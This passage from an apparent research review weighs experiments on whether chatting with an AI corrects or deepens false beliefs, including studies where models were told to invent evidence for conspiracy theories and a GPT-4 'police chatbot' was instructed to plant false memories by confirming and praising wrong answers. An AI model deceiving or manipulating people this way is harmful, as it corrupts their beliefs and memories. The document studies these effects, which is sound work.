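He et al. measured how often participants who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. The average was 0.57 for those who saw only the prediction, 0.29 for those with the dashboard and 0.11 for those who could question the GPT-4 assistant. The last two figures differ significantly. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because people with the GPT-4 assistant spent an average of 62 minutes on the experiment, against 34 for those with the dashboard.

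The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something after hearing it explained. Participants with the GPT-4 assistant were worse than the dashboard users at identifying the facts that drove the AI's predictions. The assistant's tools could show why the system had made a prediction but could not independently check whether it was correct. A participant could therefore ask sensible questions, get relevant answers and become more confident in a wrong prediction.

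These results are weak evidence about reading itself, because the dashboard was interactive too. Overall accuracy was also nearly the same, at 65% with the dashboard and 63% with the assistant. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after they had registered their design. And a general assistant that can search the web has a better chance of finding its own error than one that can only explain a prediction. Even so, the experiment weakens the assumption that an honest answer to a follow-up question will always expose a faulty first answer.

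### Talking to an AI that defends a falsehood

Costello and colleagues tested the hardest case for the argument. Their participants could question an AI that was arguing for a conspiracy theory, and on average they came to believe the theory more.

Participants gave reasons both for believing their theory and for doubting it. The researchers kept only people whose belief lay between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale, so everyone started with some doubt. Each chat opened with the participant's own description. Participants could stop any time after their second message, and the chat ended after ten. They sent four or five messages on average, and the median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes, depending on the study. In every study but the third, the researchers told the model it could invent evidence.

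The fourth study used four of the most advanced models at the time, released between mid-2025 and early 2026. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Study and participants | Model | Change in belief, in points | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092) | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| 2 (814) | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
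| 3 (818) | Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.55 | 5.9% |
| 4 (1,272 across four models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The participant counts include people whose AI argued against the theory. In the first three studies, belief in that group fell by 11 to 13 points. A language model with web access fact-checked the claims, so the figures in the last column are estimates.

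Follow-up questions did not reliably expose the falsehoods told by Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. More than four in five of their supporting claims were false, yet belief rose by 16 and 21 points. In Study 1, participants rated the AI that argued for the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. Costello and colleagues attribute this to people's inability to check claims in the middle of a conversation. A conversation in Study 1 contained about 13 concrete, checkable claims relevant to the theory, far more than anyone could look up in five minutes.

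One participant in the second study rated the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49 before the conversation and 99 after it. In the published excerpts, this person agreed with the AI's invented evidence and began to call for action, without questioning the evidence or asking for sources. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration, but being able to ask follow-up questions doesn't protect people who don't ask them.

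The argument's defenders can still reasonably reply that the experiments had no group that only read the AI's case, so nobody knows how much reading alone would have raised belief. It might have raised belief by 25 points, in which case the conversation protected people. The results show that any protection did not outweigh the AI's persuasion.

The results also depend heavily on the model. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in a further 15.6%. In the third study, the researchers also told GPT-4o to be accurate. In the minority of conversations where it did not make the case for the theory, it often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, the effect was 64% as large as in the second study, where the same model had no such instruction. The instruction to be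 accurate therefore made the AI honest in some conversations, but in most of the others it still defended the false impression with largely true claims.

### Whether readers revise the belief

The last premise has the best support. When people do hear the correction, they usually accept it.

After the AI had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have used false information. Participants then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. In the first study, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.81 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second study, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.20 points below its starting level.

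The correction more than undid the damage, which suggests that the beliefs were not deeply rooted. But the participants didn't have to notice a problem or ask about it, and the second AI had a transcript and instructions to find the falsehoods. The participants had also been told by then that the first AI might have deceived them, which could have made them distrust everything it had said, true or false. No group read only this notice, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the second conversation. Participants gave their ratings immediately afterwards, so the ratings don't show how long the correction lasts.

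Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, came closer to the case of an assistant that admits its own mistake. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used GPT-4o for its small talk. Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how far they believed the statement, chatted some more and then got a correction. One group got it from Drew itself, a second from another chatbot, "Dr. Kerry", and a third from a webpage.

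Belief in the false statement fell by 2.79 points on a seven-point scale when Drew corrected itself, 3.00 when Dr. Kerry did so and 2.61 after the webpage. The differences were not significant (p = 0.638), but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably have detected only medium or large ones. Every group received a correction, so some of the fall might have happened without one, for instance because people guessed the purpose of the second rating.

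If the result holds, learning the fact does more to change a belief than being able to discuss it. That weakens the case for conversation in one respect, because a fixed text that includes the missing fact might correct readers just as well. Conversation would then help only by supplying facts that the first answer left out.

The one clear advantage of Drew's self-correction was that people went on trusting the chatbot. They rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the webpage did. Among the people Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves also changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). The other two groups showed no such link. Sen and Lee therefore recommend that social chatbots correct their own mistakes. For somebody who wants to catch misleading answers, the lasting trust also has a drawback,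 since in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues higher trust went with lower accuracy whenever the chatbot was wrong.

Sen and Lee built the correction into the script, so Drew would have made it whatever the participant wrote. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that people revise a belief after a correction, but not the claim that people's questions prompt the correction. Their correction also retracted a false statement, as did the rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments. With the supplement reply, an assistant instead has to address the inference the man drew, which is easiest if he has written it down. When he types, "So it's been tested, good," he isn't asking anything and hasn't noticed a problem, but an honest assistant can now respond to his false belief by telling him that nobody has run the test.

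## The argument that conversation deepens false beliefs

The man with the supplement could also leave a long conversation more convinced of his false belief, because each later reply might add another true fact that seems to support it. If conversations strengthen false beliefs more often than they correct them, a static arm, in which people only read an answer, understates how misleading an assistant is in use.

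Conversation could deepen false beliefs in three ways. The AI can tailor its argument to the person's own reasons, it can present more claims, and its questions and replies can make the person think harder about the argument than a reader would.

### Tailoring, claim dose and engagement

Suppose the man writes that he is nervous because a painkiller once damaged his brother's liver. The assistant replies that doctors have recorded many cases of liver damage from that painkiller, and that no study has found any from the supplement. Both statements are true, but the comparison implies that the supplement was tested for liver damage and found safer than the painkiller. A leaflet for the general public would probably not have mentioned the painkiller.

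The argument from tailoring assumes that people reveal what would persuade them, that the AI uses this information, and that material fitted to a person persuades better than generic material. An experimenter could test the argument by giving the AI one group's reasons for their beliefs and withholding the other group's. If both groups ended up with the same beliefs, the argument would fail.

The claim-dose argument assumes that a conversation contains more claims than the text it replaces, that each extra claim adds some persuasive force, and that people don't reject the weak or misleading ones. It would fail if people who saw many claims ended up with the same beliefs as people who saw few. A long enough article could contain the same claims, so the argument isn't strictly about conversation. If an experiment presented the same claims in both formats and conversation still misled more people,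 claim dose could not be the whole explanation.

The argument from engagement draws on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory and tests part of it. According to the theory, people who think hard about the substance of an argument should change their minds more, and for longer, than people who attend passively and rely on superficial cues. Someone talking with an AI has to reply to it, so they presumably think more about the evidence than someone who skims a written answer.

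Engagement deepens a false belief only if the extra thinking it prompts produces support for the claim rather than objections to it. That premise is doubtful, since Argyle and colleagues cite political research in which closer scrutiny sometimes made people more resistant to persuasion. The argument would also fail if conversation affected beliefs no more than reading did, or if its effects faded sooner.

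### A British experiment in which conversation persuaded more

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, and most then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. They could stop after two turns but averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the statements again.

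Two of the experiments also had a static arm, in which participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the messages in one experiment, and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, wrote them in the other.

| Model | Effect of the static message, in points | Additional effect of conversation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 |
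| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). Hackenburg and colleagues describe conversation as 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure matches the table, but for GPT-4o, 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, so the 41% probably uses a slightly different baseline.

The ratings measure attitudes, so a higher rating isn't an error. The result still matters for misleading answers, because whatever makes an AI more convincing when it argues for a policy may also make it more convincing when it argues for a falsehood.

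The advantage of conversation had mostly disappeared a month later. When the researchers questioned participants in the GPT-4o experiment again, the effect of the conversation had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17 (36% of its original size), and the effect of the static message had fallen from 6.05 to 3.00 (about 50%). The lead had shrunk by 2.84 points (p = 0.019), though the estimates are rough enough that a lead of a point or so could have survived. Even so, this is poor support for the argument from engagement, since thinking harder is supposed to make a change of mind more durable.

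### What added to persuasion within the conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring by giving some of the models information about the participant. In the first experiment, these models received the participant's starting rating and a written explanation of it, which comes close to the man telling the assistant why he is worried. Later experiments added details such as age, party and trust in AI, which the researchers used to train models or to choose between possible replies. Across all the methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

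However, the researchers compared personalised conversations only with other conversations. An AI without the extra information could still respond to what the participant typed, so some tailoring probably took place in both groups. The 0.43 points therefore measure what advance information adds to an ordinary conversation.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Instructing the AI to ask about and listen to the participant's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing, was significantly less persuasive than instructing it to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing it to appeal to the participant's own moral values also did worse. The most successful instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

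The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 points.

The methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its claims were accurate about 12.5 percentage points less often. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed the same pattern.

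In the combinations of model and method that persuaded people most, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate. That works out to roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive combinations and roughly one in a typical conversation.

The inaccurate claims may have been a by-product of the method rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the usual instruction to use facts (a difference of −0.73 points, p = 0.157). That is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found no sign in the other conditions that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones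 did.

False beliefs can be harmful even when they are a by-product of persuasion. A participant who changes his mind about a policy because of the number of claims may also come to believe the seven false ones. The researchers asked about policies, so the ratings don't show how many participants believed those seven claims.

### Whether claim dose explains the difference

If each claim is worth 0.30 points, the number of extra claims needed to match the advantage of conversation is

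$$\frac{2.94}{0.30} = 9.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3.60}{0.30} = 12$$

A conversation would thus need to contain about ten to twelve more claims than the static message. The researchers estimate the value of a claim at 0.23 to 0.38 points, which widens the range to between eight and sixteen more claims.

That is more than most of the conversations could have supplied. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which would have added 5.6 × 0.30 = 1.7 points over a message with no claims, and a 200-word persuasive message surely contains some. On these figures, the number of claims explains at most about half of the difference. However, the average includes many weaker models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims in the conversations that the researchers compared with the static messages.

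The calculation also assumes that the claims caused the persuasion, which the correlation can't establish. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions did cause the differences in both claims and attitudes. But an instruction changes more than the number of claims. An AI told to use evidence may also stay on the subject and sound more confident, while one told to listen first spends several turns asking questions. Any of these differences, rather than the number of claims, could have changed people's attitudes.

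A second problem is that the 0.30 points come from comparing conversations with one another, not with articles. A claim that answers a question the man has just asked might change his belief more than the same claim in the middle of an article, or less if he is already wary.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later varied how much the AI said more directly. They compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders such as champion debaters. In one condition, they limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying. The AI then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was 4.2 points less persuasive. The number of turns can't account for the difference, because it was almost the same with the restrictions (6.4) and without them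 (6.5).

Dividing 4.2 by the 25 missing claims gives 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the earlier figure. At that rate, it would take 17 to 21 extra claims to produce the advantage of conversation over a static message. But besides removing claims, the restriction cut the average message from 294 words to 55 and slowed the replies, and participants felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. Their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell most, by nearly 12 points out of 100. This fits the claim-dose explanation but doesn't prove it.

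The same study supports the premise that people accept weak claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion, and with participants' sense of having learned a lot, about as strongly as accurate claims were.

The 2026 study did not compare conversation with reading. All of its participants had a conversation, including the control group, who chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The study shows that an AI with more to say in a conversation persuades people more, but it can't show whether reading the 37 claims in an article would have persuaded them just as much.

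### An American experiment that found no advantage

Argyle and colleagues compared conversation with reading, and their result differs from the British one. In May 2024, they ran two experiments with American adults, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. They randomly gave each participant either one of four versions of a GPT-4 argument against the participant's initial position or an unrelated exchange about board games.

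| Version | Format | Did the AI have details about the participant? | Did the AI supply arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | One message | No | Yes |
| Microtargeted message | One message | Yes | Yes |
| Direct persuasion | Six turns | Yes | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Six turns | Yes | No |

Microtargeting here means tailoring the message to the participant's self-reported age, religion, party and so on. In motivational interviewing, a technique from counselling, the interviewer asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons to change, and the researchers told GPT-4 not to introduce any new arguments.

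The researchers expected each version in the table to be more persuasive than the one above it. Nearly all of them changed attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, but the effects did not follow that order. The generic message, the microtargeted message and direct persuasion were about equally effective. The motivational interview often had the weakest effect, and on immigration its effect did not differ significantly from that of the chat about board games.

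Comparing neighbouring rows shows no clear difference from adding personal details to a single message, or from replacing the microtargeted message with six turns of argument. The motivational interview engaged participants heavily and used their own reasons, but it contained no new claims and did worst. This suggests that neither engagement nor tailoring is a sufficient explanation, and it is what the claim-dose explanation predicts.

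The researchers estimate that their experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 to 2 points between versions. If six turns of conversation had added 2.94 or 3.60 points over a single message, they would very probably have detected it.

### Why the two results might differ

The experiments differed in at least four ways that could matter.

| | Argyle and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |
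|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the comparisons with a static message |
| Length of conversation | Exactly six turns, a few minutes at most | Average of seven turns and nine minutes |
| Arguments in the two formats | Similar main arguments in each | A 200-word message against a conversation free to add claims |
| Outcome | Average of three seven-point questions | Average of three ratings from 0 to 100 |

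Since each experiment used the same model in both formats, a better model would explain the conflict only if it improved conversations more than messages. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may happen. In their experiments, conversation had a larger advantage over messages with GPT-4.5 than with GPT-4o, but the difference of 0.66 points is smaller than the margin of error, and the two experiments used different sets of issues. Nobody has tested whether the gap between formats grows with the model's ability while keeping the rest of the design the same.

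Conversation length is also a plausible explanation, though the number of turns was similar. Nine minutes allow longer replies than a few minutes do, and Argyle and colleagues warn that longer conversations might give different results. Participants in the British study could also leave early, so those who stayed for seven turns chose to, while the American participants had to finish all six. Neither study randomly varied how long people talked.

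To check whether their versions made similar arguments, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize in one sentence what the AI had told each participant. The summaries from the different versions overlapped heavily in meaning, which is evidence that conversation was not more or less effective because of a different main argument. But a one-sentence summary leaves out the number of supporting claims, so a conversation could have made the same case with twice as many facts. In the British conversations, the AI could add facts with each reply, and the researchers did not match these to the facts in the message. The 2026 study restricted the AI's messages and showed that throughput matters within conversations. Settling the question would require giving readers and talkers the same claims, which neither study did.

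The outcome scale looks like the weakest of the four explanations. A seven-point question can miss a slight shift in one person's opinion, but across many participants, some start near the boundary between two answers and change theirs, so a small average shift still shows up, with more noise. The researchers' estimate of what they could detect already allows for that noise.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Persuasion of any kind was weaker in the American study (2.5 to 4 points) than persuasion by a static message in the British one (6 to 7 points). If conversation increases a message's effect by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of points, an advantage of 41% to 52% on top of 2.5 to 4 points would be 1.0 to 2.1 points, which is at or below what Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect. However, they report that single messages were sometimes more persuasive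 than conversations, so the estimates don't consistently favour conversation. Testing the proportional explanation would need a larger replication of the American design.

It is harder to explain why persuasion was weaker among the Americans. GPT-4 always argued against their starting view, and in the British study people who began by disagreeing moved further than the average participant (15.2 points compared with 9.4), so the Americans should have moved more. The choice of issues may matter, since immigration and schools are bitterly divisive in the United States, while the British experiments covered hundreds of issues.

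The format that researchers compare with conversation can matter as much as the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with videos made by people. In their first experiment, with 5,198 participants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy and talked about his students. On a five-point scale, support rose by 0.363 with the chatbot and by 0.349 with the video (p = 0.601). Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196, a little over half their initial size.

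In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the advertisements were slightly ahead on one measure. These experiments do not isolate the effect of format because they had no static AI text for comparison, and the chatbot and the video differed in medium and author as well as in the chance to reply. They do show that a good one-way message can equal a chatbot, much as well-matched lessons often equalled tutoring in the physics experiments.

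### Combining the two arguments

The argument that conversation corrects people and the argument that it misleads them are about different groups. Correction applies to people whom the first answer misled, and new error to people whom it didn't. A single formula can cover both. Let s be the share of people misled by the first answer, r the repair rate, and d the share of the remaining people who become misled later in the conversation. After the conversation,

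$$\text{share misled} = s(1 - r) + (1 - s)d$$

Without a conversation, the share is simply s. Conversation therefore helps only if

$$s(1 - r) + (1 - s)d < s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d < \frac{s\,r}{1 - s}$$

With s = 0.6 and the hypothetical repair rate of 0.08, the first answer misleads 60 out of 100 people, and the conversation corrects 4.8 of them. The later replies cancel this gain if they mislead 12% of the other 40 people (0.6 × 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.12). If they mislead more than 12%, the conversation leaves more people misled than the first answer alone.

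The break-even point depends heavily on the first answer. The table keeps the repair rate at 0.08.

| Share misled by the first answer | Conversation helps if it newly misleads fewer than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% of the rest |
| 30% | 3.4% of the rest |
| 60% | 12% of the rest |
| 90% | 72% of the rest |

A conversation can mislead few additional people if the AI's first answer has already misled almost everybody. But when the answer misleads only one person in ten, new errors among the other nine soon outnumber the corrections. So if an assistant's first answers are mostly sound, talking with it is better than reading only if the conversation very rarely misleads people.

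None of the experiments above measured d directly. The nearest figure comes from the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 48% of the people who began by opposing a stance supported it after talking to the AI. If d were 0.48 and s were 0.6, the repair rate would have to exceed 0.48 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.32 for conversation to help, which is four times the hypothetical figure. But 0.48 is almost certainly far too high for an ordinary assistant, because the AI in the study was instructed to persuade, the outcome was an attitude, and some people would have changed their answer anyway. With an assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone, d would mostly reflect people who pick up a new error from a later reply or who type a mistaken conclusion and have the chatbot confirm it.

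The formula also counts only whether people hold a false belief, so it misses any deepening of that belief. Suppose that 60 of 100 people are misled and the conversation corrects five of them, whose ratings of the false claim each fall by 60 points. The other 55 become more certain, and their ratings each rise by 10 points, while the ratings of the 40 who were never misled stay the same. The share misled falls from 60% to 55%, but the average rating rises by (55 × 10 − 5 × 60) / 100 = 2.5 points. Costello and colleagues report average ratings, so the conversations could have corrected a minority of participants even though average belief rose when an AI argued for conspiracy theories.

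## Experiments in which both formats carried false or slanted content

Three experiments gave false or one-sided material both to people who talked with a chatbot and to people who didn't. They come closer to comparing the two formats than the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, which had no group that only read the AI's case. Overlapping teams at the MIT Media Lab ran two of the three and measured what people remembered. Google DeepMind ran the other, on Gemini 3 Pro, and measured what people supported or preferred.

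### Discussing an article with a misleading chatbot

Suppose the man reads in a newspaper article that nobody has tested his supplement's effect on the liver. He then discusses the article with a chatbot, which mentions in passing "the liver tests the article describes". If he later remembers reading about those tests, he has a false memory, a recollection of something that did not happen or happened differently. He also now attributes the chatbot's false claim to the newspaper, which he may trust more.

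Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, studied false memories in 180 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the procedure. Each participant read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, and then did a short unrelated task. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 36. One group did nothing more. Two groups read an AI-generated summary of the article; one group's summary was honest and the other's was misleading. The remaining two groups discussed the article with a chatbot, one group with an honest chatbot and the other with a misleading one. The summaries and chatbots used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the misleading ones mixed false details with true ones.

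Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether specific points had appeared in the original article. Ten were about real points and five were about the misinformation. Participants could answer yes, no or unsure, and they rated their confidence in each answer. Those who had talked with the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and recalled the fewest true points. They were also less confident in their memories than the other three groups that had read a summary or used a chatbot. The conversation seems to have muddled their memory of the whole article and added false details to it.

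The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Both can be right, because a group can average more false memories than the control group without the difference being statistically significant. The abstract fits this reading, since it uses "significantly" only for the chatbot. The summary may well have caused some false memories, but the experiment does not establish that it did.

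To show that the chatbot misled people more than the summary did, a researcher has to test the difference between those two groups directly. It isn't enough that the chatbot group differed significantly from the control group and the summary group did not. For example, the control group might wrongly accept 20% of the false points, the summary group 30% and the chatbot group 35%. In a small experiment, the chatbot group's 15-point difference from the control group might be significant and the summary group's 10-point difference might not, even though the chatbot and summary groups are only five points apart. The MIT Media Lab states in its description of the project that the chatbots produced significantly more false recollection than text-based misinformation did. This implies a direct test, but the description includes neither the test nor the size of the difference.

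Neither the abstract nor Hedrih's article gives rates for the five groups. A blog post also titled *Slip Through the Chat* reports that false memories among people who used the misleading chatbot were 2.92 times the level among those who only read the original article. The figure is second-hand, and it compares the chatbot with the control group, so it doesn't show how the chatbot compares with the summary.

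With 36 people in each group, the experiment could miss sizeable effects. The smallest difference between two groups that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{36}} \approx 0.66$$

An effect of half a standard deviation, usually considered moderate, would go undetected nearly half the time. The summary could therefore have had an effect of that size even though Hedrih reports a non-significant result.

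The honest groups make a sharper comparison possible. Even an honest conversation might cause some false memories, because people may misattribute their own remarks to the article. The effect of the false content in each format is therefore the misleading group's average minus the honest group's. With C for the chatbot groups and S for the summary groups, the extra harm from conversation is

$$(C_{\text{misleading}} - C_{\text{honest}}) - (S_{\text{misleading}} - S_{\text{honest}})$$

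In a made-up example where the average number of false memories out of five was 2.0 and 0.8 for the chatbots and 1.1 and 0.7 for the summaries, the chatbots' extra harm would be (2.0 − 0.8) − (1.1 − 0.7) = 0.8 false memories. This calculation combines the noise of four groups instead of two, so the smallest difference that 36 people per group could reliably detect rises to about 0.93 standard deviations.

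Even a clear result would leave the cause uncertain unless the chatbot and the summary contained the same false details. A summary can include all five false points, but a chatbot has to work them into a discussion that the participant partly controls. If some participants encountered fewer than five, the experiment understated what the chatbot could do. If the chatbot repeated or embellished the false points, some of its advantage came from repetition and a larger amount of false content, which a longer summary could also provide. The accounts of the experiment establish that both formats were misleading, but not that their false details matched.

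### A police chatbot that confirms false details

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues controlled the content more closely by asking every interviewed participant the same questions. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for showing that the wording of a question can alter what witnesses remember, worked on this experiment and the one with the articles.

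The researchers showed 200 people a two-and-a-half-minute silent security recording of an armed robbery at a supermarket. Viewers could not pause it. The participants then played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes to create a delay before the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

| Group | What participants did | What this adds to the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Had no interview | |
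| Survey | Answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form | The questions, five of them misleading |
| Scripted chatbot | Answered the same questions from an "AI police chatbot", which moved on to the next question after each answer | A chat window, typed answers and a police role |
| Generative chatbot | Answered the same questions from an "AI police chatbot" that used GPT-4 to respond to the answers | Contingent replies |

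One of the misleading questions asked whether there was a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A participant who answers yes or no about the camera leaves the false detail about the car unchallenged. The supplement reply also leaves people to assume something false, but it contains only true statements.

The two chatbots had the same questions, chat window and supposed connection to the police, and participants typed their answers to both. Only the generative chatbot reacted to those answers, so comparing these two groups isolates the effect of the replies, which the experiment with the articles could not do. The survey group is a weaker comparison because it had no chat window and no police officer, real or artificial.

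The researchers instructed the generative chatbot to mislead participants. They told it to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence" when a participant gave either the correct answer or the false one the researchers wanted to plant, and to suggest that most people had said otherwise when a participant contradicted the planted detail. The chatbot usually added further details. When one participant answered yes to the question about the camera, it told them that they were correct and that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and it praised their attention to detail.

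After another break, participants answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). An answer above 4 to any of the five questions about planted details counted as a false memory. All but six participants answered the same questions again a week later.

| Group | False memories immediately, out of 5 | One week later, out of 5 |
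|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

The 36.4% figure for the generative chatbot is the average share of planted details that participants accepted (1.82 of five), although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users whom the chatbot misled. The share of participants who accepted at least one detail could be much higher.

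The researchers could not ask people about the recording before they had seen it, so a belief shift cannot be calculated in the usual way. Because random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, subtracting the control group's average from each group's average serves the same purpose. Immediately after the interview, the survey raised false memories by 10.8 percentage points, the scripted chatbot by 16.0 and the generative chatbot by 25.6. The misleading questions alone therefore account for less than half of the generative chatbot's effect. The chat window and the police role account for about 5 points, which is well within the range of chance, and the generative chatbot's replies account for 9.6.

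| Comparison | p immediately | p one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbot and control | < 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Generative chatbot and survey | 0.012 | 0.148 |
| Generative chatbot and scripted chatbot | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Scripted chatbot and survey | 0.594 | 0.678 |
| Scripted chatbot and control | 0.001 | 0.123 |
| Survey and control | 0.006 | 0.093 |

A week later, only the difference between the generative chatbot and the control group was still significant, but the estimated effect of the generative chatbot's replies had hardly changed. Immediately after the conversation, people who used the generative chatbot had on average 0.48 more false memories than people who used the scripted one. After a week, they had 0.42 more. Rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, run from −0.01 to 0.97 for the first difference and from −0.05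 to 0.89 for the second. The first difference was reported as significant and the second was not, but they are equally weak evidence for an effect of similar size. An experiment would need several times as many people to show whether the replies added close to one false memory or almost none.

The gap between the generative chatbot and the control group shrank from 1.28 false memories to 0.82 because the control group's false memories nearly doubled in a week. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused the recording with later suggestions or with their own imagination. The control group had no interview, but the memory test had asked them about a car, a knife and a tattoo, and these questions may have suggested those details to them. If so, the control group was a less reliable baseline in the second test.

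Confidence in false memories changed differently. On a scale from 0 to 3, people who had talked with the generative chatbot rated theirs at 1.02 immediately, compared with 0.81 for the scripted chatbot, 0.84 for the survey and 0.48 for the control group. The three interviewed groups did not differ significantly from one another at that point. After a week, the rating was 1.12 for the generative chatbot and 0.79 for the scripted one, a significant difference (p = 0.034). The generative chatbot's replies may therefore have done more to maintain people's confidence in their false memories than to create new ones. Confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between the groups at either time, whereas the misleading chatbot lowered it in the experiment with the articles.

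Voicing a doubt did not protect one participant from the chatbot's false suggestion. The chatbot asked about a robber with a tattoo, and the participant replied that they weren't sure there had been one. The chatbot treated this doubt as a sign of poor observation, saying that the participant's answer did not match its records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss and that only a few people had noticed it. In the memory test, the participant reported having seen a robber with a tattoo. Yet this participant had sensed that something was wrong and said so, which most misled readers are unlikely to do.

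Comparing the generative chatbot with the scripted one isolates the effect of the replies, but it cannot show which feature of them mattered. The generative chatbot responded to each person, but it also repeated the false details, added new ones, praised the participant and cited what other witnesses had supposedly seen. A fixed message stating that the camera had recorded the robbers' car might have worked just as well. The replies also adapted to participants only in a limited way, since much of what the chatbot wrote depended on whether the participant had given the answer the question suggested. A script with two prepared responses to each misleading question could have produced much the same interview.

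The researchers also looked for traits that made people more susceptible. People formed more false memories if they had less experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general, or more interest in crime investigations. But the analysis estimated 17 such relationships, so about one would be expected to appear significant by chance. The two results about experience would remain significant after correcting for this, but the one about interest in crime investigations (p = 0.012) would not.

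### Slanted cards and a chatbot with a goal

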